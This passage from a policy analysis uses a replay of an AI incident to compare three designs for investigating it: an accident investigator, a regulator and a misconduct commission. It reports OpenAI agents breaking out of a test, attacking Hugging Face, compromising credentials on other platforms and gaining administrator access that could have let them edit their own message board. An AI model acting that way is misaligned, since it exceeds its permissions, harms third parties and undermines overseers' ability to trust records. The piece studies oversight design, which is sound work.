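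| 27 July–9 August: METR makes its first two visits | Emails and board papers | Agents' records back to May; reruns of the model; interviews | Agents' records; written answers drafted with lawyers |
| 10–30 August: OpenAI records the Medicare breach, then publishes its report | Private testimony from on-call staff and managers | The Medicare record; a first public account of the attack | The Medicare record; changes to OpenAI's tests |
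| September: outsiders find the wiki posts | Leaders' sworn accounts of what they knew | Technical links between the wiki and the attack | Evidence for a fine over late reporting |
| Probably still unknown in December | Why training produced the behaviour | Whether anyone hid the wiki activity on purpose | Whether the regulator's own checks had failed |

Until the middle of July, the reporting rule matters more than the choice of body. A report about the failed server would have been due three days before the attack. Only the regulator could have ordered OpenAI to stop, and it would have needed to recognize that the server failure was a sign of something much worse. OpenAI missed this even though it had all the records, and took about a week after the attack to work out what had happened, according to Jackson and Ford. None of the three designs would have been likely to prevent the break-in.

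The accident investigator would have added most from 16 July onwards, because it could have collected evidence outside OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had logs of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and that the attackers had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. An investigator could have asked all five platforms for their records and checked OpenAI's account against them.

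An early preservation order might also have produced better evidence. METR studied a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the computers that held the board, so they could probably have edited the messages. METR thinks they are unlikely to have done so but cannot rule it out. An order to every developer on 16 July might have secured a copy before the agents got that access, though OpenAI did not yet know that it held the evidence.

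In August, the accident investigator could have tested explanations that METR had to leave untested. It could have run the withdrawn model on OpenAI's premises, with and without impossible tasks, and examined whether the rewards in training made agents more likely to break out. It would also have had a good chance of learning about the Medicare breach in time to tell Australia weeks before OpenAI did.

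The regulator would have had much the same records as the accident investigator, and could have made OpenAI act on them. But OpenAI's engineers would have known that the company might be fined because of their answers, and would have prepared those answers with its lawyers. The regulator might also have had to explain why it had accepted OpenAI's testing arrangements in the spring.

The misconduct commission looks slow and rather useless until September, when the question changes from what the agents did to what OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki and when they knew it. At the pace of the Australian commissions, though, it would still be taking evidence in December.

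### Explaining incidents and exposing misconduct

The replay suggests that governments are trying to do two different jobs. One is to explain why a system went wrong so that other developers can avoid the same mistake. The other is to find out whether people lied about safety, hid an incident or punished someone for reporting it.

An accident investigator suits the first job because people speak more freely when nobody is assigning blame. The on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test in June can best explain why it looked harmless.

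The second job needs a misconduct investigator because the question is motive. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a case of misalignment. That may be an honest change of mind, but the same distinction between security and misalignment is behind the company's silence about the wiki. An accident investigator could establish when OpenAI changed the classification, but finding out why would probably take sworn testimony.

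Outsiders also need a company's internal emails to settle a dispute over why someone was dismissed, because the company can nearly always give another reason. Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing.

Existing agencies can already investigate some false statements about safety. In its October subpoenas, the FTC asked for both marketing materials and internal documents, which an agency would compare to check whether a company told customers one thing and its staff another. State attorneys general can do similar work. There are gaps in the coverage of statements to governments and concealment that harms no customer, and these agencies can settle a case without telling the public what they found. Legislatures could close much of this gap by making it an offence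 to mislead an AI investigator or regulator about safety, and by requiring an existing agency to report its findings.

Only the accident investigator would have to be built from nothing. It should come first because most of the known incidents look more like accidents than frauds, and because its technical findings would help anyone who later investigated the company for deceit.

The accident investigator and the misconduct investigator would sometimes want to question the same engineer. The law could let them share company records and test results freely but keep accident interviews confidential, except where a witness lied in one. The misconduct investigator would then have to build its case from documents and its own questioning. Some guilty people might escape punishment as a result. But without this protection, engineers might refuse to talk, as the pipeline operator's employees did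 after the Bellingham explosion.

A small country might not be able to afford two teams of AI specialists. Australia could reasonably put both teams in one agency, with separate staff and files, and let them share the experts who rerun models. But it should not give both jobs to the same investigator, who would have to promise engineers protection while also looking for someone to blame.
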